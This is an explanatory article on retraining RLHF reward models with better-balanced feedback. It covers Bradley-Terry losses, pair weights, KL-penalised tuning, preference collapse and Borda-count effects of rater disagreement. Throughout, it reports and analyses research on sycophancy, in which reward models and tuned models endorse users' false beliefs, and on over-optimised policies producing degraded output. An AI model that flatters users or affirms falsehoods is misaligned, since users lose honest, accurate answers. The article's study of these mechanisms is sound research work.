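# Retraining Reward Models on Better-Balanced Human Feedback: What It Can and Cannot Fix

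## How a reward model learns from human comparisons, and what bias means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how much people would prefer that answer. Developers of language models train it on human comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the one they prefer. They then tune a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Because the reward model learns from human choices, the habits, blind spots and makeup of the group that made them can influence the language model. One proposed remedy is to retrain the reward model on feedback that has better-balanced content or comes from a more representative group of people, or to give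 the existing comparisons different weights.

### From prompts to a tuned model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally tune the language model against the reward model. The language model being tuned is called the *policy*. The *base model* of a policy or reward model is the already trained model it starts from.

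OpenAI's InstructGPT, the template for many later systems, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 to tune the policy, according to Lambert. Training recipes have grown a lot since. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, has a stage with about a million preference pairs. As of 2026, leading models go through many rounds of training, some using RLHF and others rewarding answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

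For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, an early project, about 80 contractors read Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and picked the summary they thought better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with an assistant built by the AI company Anthropic. At each turn, the crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. They recorded their choice on an eight-level scale, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, but the training data kept only which reply they preferred, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

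Human comparisons produce *preference pairs*, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. "Chosen" means only that the person preferred that answer to the other one. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair can be wrong.

### The Bradley-Terry rule and the loss

To turn choices into scores, most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons. If answers A and B to prompt *x* have scores *r*(*x*, A) and *r*(*x*, B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

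$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference matters. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible, which amounts to making this loss small, on average, over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

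Suppose a rater compares two answers to the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One gives three benefits in a sentence, and the other gives the same three as a numbered list. A partly trained reward model scores the sentence 1.2 and the list 0.7, but the rater picks the list. The model's probability for that choice was σ(−0.5), or about 0.38, so the loss is −log 0.38, or about 0.97. A training step raises the list's score and lowers the sentence's. If the scores move to 1.1 for the list and 0.8 for the sentence, the probability of the rater's choice rises to 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.55.

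One pair has little effect on a reward model, but thousands that favor the same feature teach it to favor that feature too. The exercise answers come from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which also examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public collection that developers have used to train many reward models. Where only one answer used list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. If the two kinds of answer were equally good in every other respect, the loss would be lowest when the reward model scored the list higher by log(0.655/0.345), about 0.64, whatever the list contained. But some questions call for a list, and an answer with tidy formatting may also have better content, so some of the 0.64 is probably deserved. We can't determine how much from the percentage alone.

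### One weight per pair

Most proposals for repairing the feedback come down to a small change in this loss. Give each pair *i* a weight *w*ᵢ:

$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{i,\text{chosen}}) - r(x_i, y_{i,\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Ordinary training gives every pair a weight of 1. Dropping a pair sets its weight to 0, duplicating it sets the weight to 2, and reweighting can set it to any value between or beyond these. A new pair also fits the formula if we treat its weight as 0 before it was collected.

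In the list example, the best-fitting gap becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the total weight on pairs the list won to the total weight on pairs it lost. With 1,000 such pairs, 655 won and 345 lost, a developer can bring the gap to zero by deleting 310 of the wins at random or by giving each loss a weight of about 1.9. Deletion throws away nearly a third of the pairs, while upweighting magnifies any mistakes raters made on the losses. If every list in the data is also the longer answer, neither method can separate a preference for lists from a preference for length, and the developer needs new pairs.

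Developers have used weights like these since InstructGPT, though for a different purpose. InstructGPT's raters ranked 4 to 9 answers per prompt, producing 6 to 36 pairs. Lambert explains that the developers divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs so that prompts with many answers did not dominate and the reward model did not overfit to them. For Llama 2, Meta changed the loss without reweighting it. When raters strongly preferred one answer, Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference, so the reward model needed a wider gap on that pair to reach the same loss. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it.

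### Tuning against the score

The reward model was trained on a limited range of answers, and outside that range its scores can be nonsense. OpenAI's summarisation team optimised policies more and more strongly against the same reward model and found that the summaries eventually got worse. In one example, a 28-year-old man had asked on Reddit whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, and an over-optimised policy's summary of his post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

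Developers therefore charge the policy for straying from its base model. They look for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has drifted from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the price of drifting: a large β keeps the policy near its base model, and a small β means more *optimisation pressure*. (Some papers use the opposite convention. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, for instance, write the penalty with 1/β, so that a larger β means more pressure.)

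This problem has an exact solution, which real training only approximates. In the ideal policy, each answer's probability is its probability under the base model multiplied by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the list scores 0.3 more than the sentence, the odds of the list over the sentence rise by a factor of 1.35 when β is 1 and by a factor of about 20 when β is 0.1. A small difference in scores can therefore become a large difference in behaviour.

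*Best-of-N* applies the same kind of pressure without any tuning. The system draws N answers from an unchanged language model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first. A larger N increases the pressure. Researchers find the method useful for studying reward models because any shift in behaviour must come from the scores.

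### Four ways a tilt gets in

*Surface bias* is reward for features such as length, lists or jargon beyond what they add to quality. OpenAI's labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policy ended up writing summaries of the maximum length allowed. When the team controlled for length, its mid-sized model's win rate against human-written summaries fell from 70% to 65%, so length explained some of the apparent improvement but not most of it. A change in the data can address this sort of bias fairly directly, by including pairs in which the shorter or plainer answer is preferred because it is better.

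A reward model has *agreement bias* if it rewards endorsing the user's stated view even when that view is wrong. The resulting behaviour is called *sycophancy*. Suppose a user asks a factual question and adds "I think the answer is X", where X is false. One answer confirms X and the other corrects it. If raters tend to prefer the confirming answer, perhaps because it seems kinder, the reward model learns to score agreement more highly. Shapira and colleagues stress that only pairs like this, with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer, can determine how the model scores one relative to the other. Human feedback can therefore address agreement bias, provided that it contains such pairs and that someone who knows the truth has labelled them. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that agreement bias can arise because raters favour what they already believe. They conjecture that this effect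 is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did.

*Rater-pool bias* arises when raters differ from the people the model is meant to serve. OpenAI reports a related problem from an earlier project, in which raters often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average, and the trained models were worse as a result. For a later project, the company trained its raters more closely and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. This fixes a mismatch between raters and researchers, but not one between researchers and readers. OpenAI wrote that where people disagree about the right behaviour, developers should hire raters from the groups that the technology will affect. Developers can address rater-pool bias by adding new raters or, if the pool already includes some raters from under-represented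 groups, by giving their ratings more weight.

The last source of bias is outside the preference pairs. A reward model starts as a language model, and *inherited bias* is any bias it keeps from that model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Feedback can correct this bias only by overwriting it. In the paper's training runs, more preference pairs narrowed the gap between base models but did not close it in every comparison. Choosing a different base model addresses inherited bias more directly,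 but may only replace one bias with another.

### Balanced content and representative raters

"Better-balanced feedback" can mean two different things, and a dataset can have either without the other. A dataset has *balanced content* with respect to some feature if that feature no longer predicts which answer won. It has *representative raters* if the mix of raters matches a stated population on stated traits, such as age or region.

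Suppose fifty contractors in one city compare 10,000 pairs of answers. Lists win half the time, longer answers win half the time, and the political prompts split evenly between left and right, so the content is balanced on those features. But when a user asks for a joke about religion, the reward model's scores reflect only these fifty people's sense of what is funny and what is offensive, and reweighting the pairs by list use or length won't add anyone else's.

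Suppose a thousand raters match the national census on age, sex, region and education, and 60% of them believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains. They compare an answer that repeats the myth with one that corrects it, and each picks the answer that fits their own belief. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these comparisons learns to score the myth higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, even though the sampling was flawless.

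A claim that a dataset is balanced also has to specify which feature is balanced. As Shapira and colleagues note, a dataset can have equal numbers of prompts from both sides of a controversy and still teach agreement bias, because raters may reward agreement with whichever side the user takes. Such a dataset is balanced by topic, but agreement with the user still predicts which response raters prefer.

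### Biased compared with what?

Whether a reward model counts as biased depends on the standard used to judge it, and different standards can give different results. Bharadwaj and colleagues use human preference as the standard, so an ideal model favours answers that exaggerate a feature about as often as people do, which need not be half the time. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature, and compared the majority vote with the models' choices. The models they tested preferred the list version in 89.5% of cases. This would be a large bias if layout should not matter, but people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, the lowest rate of any feature. The models also preferred sycophantic answers roughly as often as people did overall, although the two often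 differed on individual pairs.

That last result is not reassuring if the standard is truth. Shapira and colleagues count any endorsement of a false belief as a failure, no matter how many people would have chosen it, and they regard sycophancy as a property of human preferences that the reward model has learned correctly. If they are right, a reward model trained on a more representative sample of those preferences would be just as sycophantic.

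RLHF does not supply the standard for a good response. OpenAI says its method cannot determine what a model's behaviour should be, and Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". The choice of standard matters because each one calls for a different repair. Lambert contrasts asking who is the president of the United States with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. For the first question, a developer wants labels from someone who has checked the answer, and a representative sample of guesses would be worse. For the second, there is nothing to check, so the choice of raters is more or less the standard. Summaries fall in between, because OpenAI could define a good one and train its contractors to apply that definition. A preference dataset for a general assistant contains all of these kinds of prompt, so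 a balancing rule that suits one kind can easily make the labels for the others worse.

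## Theory: how a small tilt in the labels grows in the language model

Tuning turns small differences in score into large differences in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues use this fact to trace agreement bias from raters' choices to the finished model. They first treat the reward model as fixed and work out when tuning against it makes a policy more sycophantic. Then they work out what raters must have done to produce such a reward model.

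### From scores to behaviour

Take a prompt in which the user signals a false belief, and let *g* be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for an answer that corrects it. Write *k* for 1/β, so that *k* measures optimisation pressure and a KL price of 0.2 means a pressure of 5. For the ideal policy, the change in how often the model endorses the belief is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\,e^{kr}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{kr}\big]}.$$

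The covariance is positive when, among the answers the base model already gives, the endorsing ones tend to have higher values of *e*^(*kr*). The denominator is always positive, so tuning increases sycophancy in exactly those cases. If the base model agrees with probability *p*, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of *e*^(*kr*) over agreeing and correcting answers, the change becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

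Suppose all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another. The base model agrees 30% of the time. Raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which gives a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. At pressure 5, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*^(5 × 0.405), about 7.6. The odds rise from 0.43 to 3.25, so the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 76.5%.

Suppose a developer retrains the reward model on better feedback, in which raters pick the agreeing answer only 52% of the time. The gap falls to 0.080, but agreement still rises, to 39%. The table gives the agreement rate after tuning for these and other cases.

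| Raters picking the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Pressure 1 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 39.1% | 76.5% | 96.1% |
| 52% | 0.080 | 31.7% | 39.0% | 48.8% |
| 50% | 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 40% | −0.405 | 22.2% | 5.3% | 0.7% |

Retraining removed four-fifths of the gap, but pressure multiplies the remainder. If the developer later raised the pressure from 5 to 25, agreement would return to about 76%. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which means pressures of 10 to 100. At a pressure of 100, the ideal policy would agree 99.9% of the time even with the 52% tilt.

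In the bottom row, where raters know the facts and pick the correction 60% of the time, the same mechanism lowers agreement to about 5%. An even split is therefore the wrong target for factual questions, since it leaves the policy as sycophantic as its base model. A better base model also helps, because *p*(1 − *p*) is small when the model rarely agrees with false beliefs. With *p* at 1%, a 60% tilt toward agreement at pressure 5 would raise agreement to only about 7%.

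Best-of-N has a similar formula. Let *U* be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If no two answers tie, the change in agreement is *N* times the covariance of *g* with *U*^(*N*−1), so only the ranking of the scores matters. The two-score example has many ties, so we count directly. The system returns a correction only if all *N* draws are corrections, which makes the rate of agreement 1 − 0.7^*N*. That is 76% for four draws and 99.7% for sixteen, whether the gap is 0.405 or 0.080, so retraining from 60% to 52% would not change the rate. With real reward models, the scores of agreeing answers and corrections overlap, and a smaller gap lets more corrections score highest.

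### From labels to scores

The reward gap comes from mixed pairs, which set an agreeing answer *y*₁ against a correcting answer *y*₀. Shapira and colleagues summarise raters' choices on these pairs by the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

$$B=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, *B* equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. This is because the loss is lowest when the reward model's probability for each pair matches the raters'. Each difference in scores then equals that pair's log-odds, and averaging over mixed pairs gives the result. Under weak pressure, agreement changes by roughly *k* × *p*(1 − *p*) × *B*, so the sign of *B* determines whether sycophancy rises or falls.

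Average log-odds can favour corrections even when agreement wins more often. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are crude flattery and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs, yet *B* is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09, so corrections have the higher average score. A developer auditing the dataset might wrongly conclude that training will not increase agreement. At pressure 5, the flattery almost disappears, but the other agreeing answers become more common, and total agreement rises from 30% to about 75%. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement can win nearly all comparisons and still have the lower average score, and that strong pressure can move behaviour in the opposite direction from weak pressure.

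Real raters may not follow the Bradley-Terry model, which requires log-odds to add up. If answer X beats Y by 1 and Y beats Z by 1, X must beat Z by 2. Shapira and colleagues construct four answers whose win rates break this rule, with *B* at 0.316 but a fitted reward gap of −0.066. They also prove that if the true and fitted win rates on mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average, the gap is at least *B* − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ at 0.1 and ε at two percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22. The original tilt of 0.405 is larger than that, but the retrained tilt of 0.080 is not, so after retraining the modelling error could determine the sign of the reward gap.

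### Why covering both sides is not enough

*B* is defined for each prompt, including anything the user has said in it, so balancing a dataset by topic may not bring *B* to zero. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts from users who favour nuclear power and 1,000 from users who oppose it. Each prompt has two answers, one that endorses the user's view and one that disputes it, and raters pick the endorsing answer 60% of the time. Pro-nuclear answers win 600 of the first 1,000 comparisons and 400 of the second, or half of the total, so the dataset looks balanced by topic. But raters preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 1,200 of the 2,000 comparisons, and the reward model can learn this pattern because its input includes the prompt.

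Language models behave this way. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses the term "moral sycophancy" for siding with whichever party to a conflict is asking, so the model contradicts itself when both parties ask. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), models were more likely to clear people of wrongdoing when replying to them directly than when judging the same actions independently.

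A developer could balance the nuclear dataset on agreement by giving each of the 800 losing endorsements a weight of 1.5. On factual prompts, though, the same method would remove the reward for agreeing with users even when they are right. To remove it only when users are wrong, someone has to know which users are wrong.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that people make agreement bias worse by rating answers to their own prompts. Suppose raters pick the answer that matches their own belief 90% of the time. Someone who wrote a mistaken prompt will then pick the answer that agrees with it 90% of the time. Independent raters will pick that answer only 26% of the time if a fifth of them share the mistake, but 58% of the time if 60% share it, so they help much less with popular misconceptions. They don't help where raters prefer agreement because it seems kinder. The conjecture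 matters for any system that learns from users' ratings of their own conversations.

### The tests

To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions from factual benchmarks and added pressure from the user, either a wrong suggestion ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer. They generated 128 answers to each prompt, instructing the model to endorse the user's position in half and correct it in the other half. They scored the answers with three public reward models, the largest about 17 times the size of the smallest.

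On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than answers that corrected the user. This share was similar across benchmarks and reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, the reward models gave corrections the higher average score.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model. Sycophancy rose with N where the gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction, as the theory predicts. A public RLHF version of the same model was also more sycophantic overall than the model they used. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers did not tune the RLHF version themselves against the reward models they had measured.

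The 30 to 40% figure is also approximate because an instruction to endorse the user may make answers more assertive or more encouraging, and the experiment did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also had nothing to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

More importantly for retraining, the experiments start from finished reward models, so they support only the step from scores to behaviour. The step from labels to scores relies on the proofs, although *ELEPHANT* (2025) reports that existing preference datasets implicitly reward sycophantic behaviour. Nobody in this study retrained a reward model on less tilted labels to see whether the policy improved by the predicted amount.

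### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues consider it often infeasible to remove human bias at its source. They propose correcting the reward instead, by subtracting a penalty λ from any answer that agrees with a false belief. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base model, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary tuned policy. There is exactly one, and a developer would get it by tuning against the corrected reward with

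$$\lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}.$$

In the two-score example, λ equals the gap, 0.405, and agreement stays at 30%, compared with 39% after retraining. The penalty does not change the relative odds among corrections or among agreeing answers, so it preserves whatever else the reward model has learned about them. Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a single value for all prompts, which keeps sycophancy at the base model's level on average but lets it rise on some prompts.

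The base model's own 30% remains, and it may have little to do with pleasing the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models also shift their answers towards positions attributed to other sources, especially sources presented as reliable. If sycophancy is partly a tendency to give too much weight to anything in the prompt, removing the tilt from the reward by either method would not remove that part.

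A penalty of this kind has worked in one experiment. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations. They subtracted the probe's output from the reward and used best-of-N, with up to 32 draws, to choose feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As N grew, the user's opinion influenced the feedback more under the original reward and less under the corrected one. However, flattery about a poem differs from endorsing a false belief, and Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle.

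The penalty requires a detector that can recognise agreement and a way to identify which of the user's beliefs are false. Agreeing answers that the detector misses go unpenalised, so tuning makes them more common. Suppose that, in the running example, the detector misses a tenth of the agreeing answers, perhaps those that endorse the belief only by implication. At pressure 5, total agreement rises to about 42%, slightly higher than after retraining. At pressure 10 it reaches 74%, and even an unlimited penalty on the detected answers would lower it only to 71%.

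Current detectors make a fair number of mistakes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked a language-model grader on 299 answers labelled by three of the authors, who had settled their disagreements by discussion before the comparison. The grader caught every case of inappropriate agreement but flagged about one in seven acceptable answers. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a model that graded answers for a sycophancy benchmark matched human labels fairly well, but when it differed from the majority, it almost always marked a correct answer as incorrect. Errors in one direction don't average out, so a policy tuned against such a grader could learn to avoid good answers.

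Retraining needs no detector during tuning, but it needs raters who can recognise a false belief and prefer to see it corrected. A developer could use both methods, which would leave a smaller gap for the penalty to cancel and reduce amplification in cases the detector misses.

### Where the idealisations matter

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can fit them and a tuning procedure that reaches the exact optimum. Its general setting is still current, since Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty. But real tuning usually stops short of the ideal policy, so the percentages in the example indicate the direction and relative size of effects more reliably than the behavior of a particular model.

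Finite data also limits what a developer can verify, because estimating a win rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 independent mixed comparisons. With fewer, a 52% tilt can easily look like an even split. The network may also be unable to represent the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid, and predicts that a weak KL penalty will then push the policy towards a narrow set of answers.

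### Preference collapse

The arithmetic by which tuning multiplies mistaken answers also applies when people simply want different things. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that the tuned policy can suppress the minority's preference even if the reward model reproduces exactly how a population divides. They call the extreme case *preference collapse*.

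With two answers, tuning multiplies the base model's odds by the population's odds raised to the power 1/β. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, the base model favors neither answer and β is 0.1, the policy gives the first answer more than 99.9% of the time. This limits what recruiting representative raters can achieve. Suppose a developer's original raters split 90 to 10 and a representative sample splits 70 to 30. Retraining on the representative sample makes the reward model right about the population, but the minority's answer goes from about one response in 3.5 billion to one in 4,800, a change few users would notice.

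The base model also distorts the result, even when β is 1 and the exponent has no effect. If 60% of people prefer the first answer but the base model favours the second by nine to one, the tuned policy gives the majority's answer only 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from two small models and found that the base model's preference for one answer over the other was usually close to 0% or 100%. They suspect that answer length is the cause, since a model's probability for an answer shrinks with every additional word. More or better comparisons can't fix this distortion, because it occurs even when the reward model is correct.

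Their remedy is to change the tuning objective. They replace the KL term with the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The optimal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to *e*^*r*, so a 70 to 30 split among people becomes a 70 to 30 split in the answers. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference matching* and intend it only for prompts without a single correct answer. On a factual question, the policy would repeat a myth 60% of the time if 60% of raters preferred it.

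Without the KL term, which keeps the policy close to the base model, their smaller model also began to write gibberish. The researchers therefore kept that term for answers to which the base model gives a very low probability and used the entropy term for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's (zero is a perfect match) from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B. In the Llama run, the text became somewhat less natural by the usual statistical measure, and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or pieces of words).

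Slocum and colleagues propose a more adjustable version, with separate weights for staying near the base model and for keeping answers varied. One setting reproduces the population's split exactly, but in their experiments, settings between that one and ordinary tuning worked best. They think label noise may be one reason. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and if much of that disagreement is random error, giving extra weight to the majority removes some of the error.

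## Theory: what a single score can represent when raters disagree

Preference collapse arises during tuning, even if the reward model is accurate. With two answers to a prompt, a reward model can always match the share of people who prefer each one. With three or more it often can't, because it gives each answer only one score, and the combined choices of people with different tastes may not fit any set of scores. Training then produces a compromise that depends on who the raters are and which answers they compare.

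### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example, since the reward model receives only the prompt and the answers. The rater's instructions can be another. Bai and colleagues asked raters for the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the more harmful one in others, but a reward model trained on all the comparisons does not receive those instructions.

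Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average chance that an answer beats the alternatives. (In the voting rule of the same name, a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.) The proof starts from a condition that holds for every answer *a* when the loss is at its minimum:

$$\lambda\, r(a)+\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}P(a\succ c).$$

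The right side adds up how often raters prefer *a* to each alternative. The left side adds up the reward model's predictions of those frequencies, plus a term from a small penalty λ on large scores. Since the left side grows with *a*'s score, an answer that wins more often must have a higher score.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Without the penalty, an answer that always wins would need an infinite score. The result covers the order of the scores but not the gaps between them, which matter for tuning. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend it to cases where some answers come up more often than others. But Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no obvious way to extend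 it to pairs whose two answers are not drawn independently. Such pairs include those in which a developer edits one answer to produce the other, which is one way to balance content.

Suppose 60% of raters rank answer A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Everyone chooses according to their ranking, and each pair comes up equally often.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Fitted score |
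|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but 40% actually would. If the base model gave all three answers equally often, a policy trained from it at an optimisation pressure of 10 would give B about 95% of the time.

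This result may be acceptable, since everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of raters rank A last. If each step up the ranking adds the same value for every rater, B also has the higher average value. But nobody chose this way of settling the disagreement, and a developer who expects the reward model to follow the majority will be wrong about this prompt.

### Who rates, and what they compare

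If the dataset contains no comparisons with C, A wins by 60 to 40. Including C makes B win, even though nobody prefers C to B. When all three answers are equally common, A wins only if more than two-thirds of raters support it. More generally, if C makes up a share *c* of the sampled answers, and A and B are equally common, A needs the support of a share of raters above (1 + *c*)/2.

Suppose the target population splits 70 to 30. A developer can correct the 60 to 40 pool by giving each comparison from an A supporter a weight of about 1.17 and each of the others a weight of 0.75. A's Borda count rises to 0.7, B's falls to 0.65, and A wins. If the population splits 65 to 35, reweighting to match it narrows the gap but leaves B ahead. The developer could also make A win without reweighting the raters, by reducing C to less than a fifth of the sampled answers. The ranking therefore depends on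 which answers are sampled as well as on who rates them.

Near-duplicate answers have a similar effect, and they are probably common because answers sampled from a language model tend to cluster around a few meanings and styles (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). In the example, adding a near-copy of C raises the share that A needs to 75%. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) tested this with descriptions of Paris, using GPT-4o-mini both to write them and to play raters with different tastes. Adding near-copies significantly changed the average rewards for descriptions about art and romance. The rewards barely changed with a version of the loss that weights each answer according to how similar it is to the others. This method also reweights the data, but it corrects the mix of answers rather than the mix of people.

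Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to examine how often real disagreements have this structure. They estimated how strongly different groups of respondents favoured each option, then calculated the Borda ranking that would result if the options appeared in comparisons with different frequencies. For 306 questions, about a fifth of the total, some change in the frequencies altered the ranking, and for 136 it altered the top option. In half of the 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from one option to another was enough. The options were survey answers rather than chatbot responses, so these proportions may not carry over to preference data.

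Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the A supporters in the example claim to prefer C to B, B's count drops to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins with 0.6. Paid contractors who rate thousands of unrelated answers have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might try it.

### How strongly people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot that learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This saves most customers a little reading time, but some low-income students don't find out how they could afford college. More representative raters would not solve this problem as long as most students have no use for the grant.

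Binary choices record which answer each person prefers but very little about how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 20% of raters prefer X to Y by a gap of 5 in their own personal scores, and the other 80% prefer Y by a gap of 0.5. If each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, the minority picks X 99.3% of the time and the majority picks it 37.8% of the time, so X wins almost exactly half of the comparisons overall. An indifferent population would produce the same data, so the reward model gives X and Y the same score, even though X's average personal score is 0.6 higher. This happens because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. If the minority cared twice as much, its rate of choosing X could rise only from 99.3% to nearly 100%.

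Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average preference from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. But Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda ranking and the average ranking normally agree if individual differences amount to random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary carelessness may therefore do little harm to the ranking. The theory gives more reason to worry about prompts where a particular group has much more at stake than everyone else.

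### What learning the average requires

Shirali and colleagues work mainly with direct preference optimisation, which tunes the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but their analysis also applies to RLHF. Their target is the average of people's scores, though they note that how to combine preferences is ultimately a social and policy question.

Their least demanding method requires only a record of which pairs of comparisons came from the same person. If each person's answers are consistent but differ from other people's, the raters really disagree. The developer can then estimate how much they disagree and make a partial, approximate correction to the loss.

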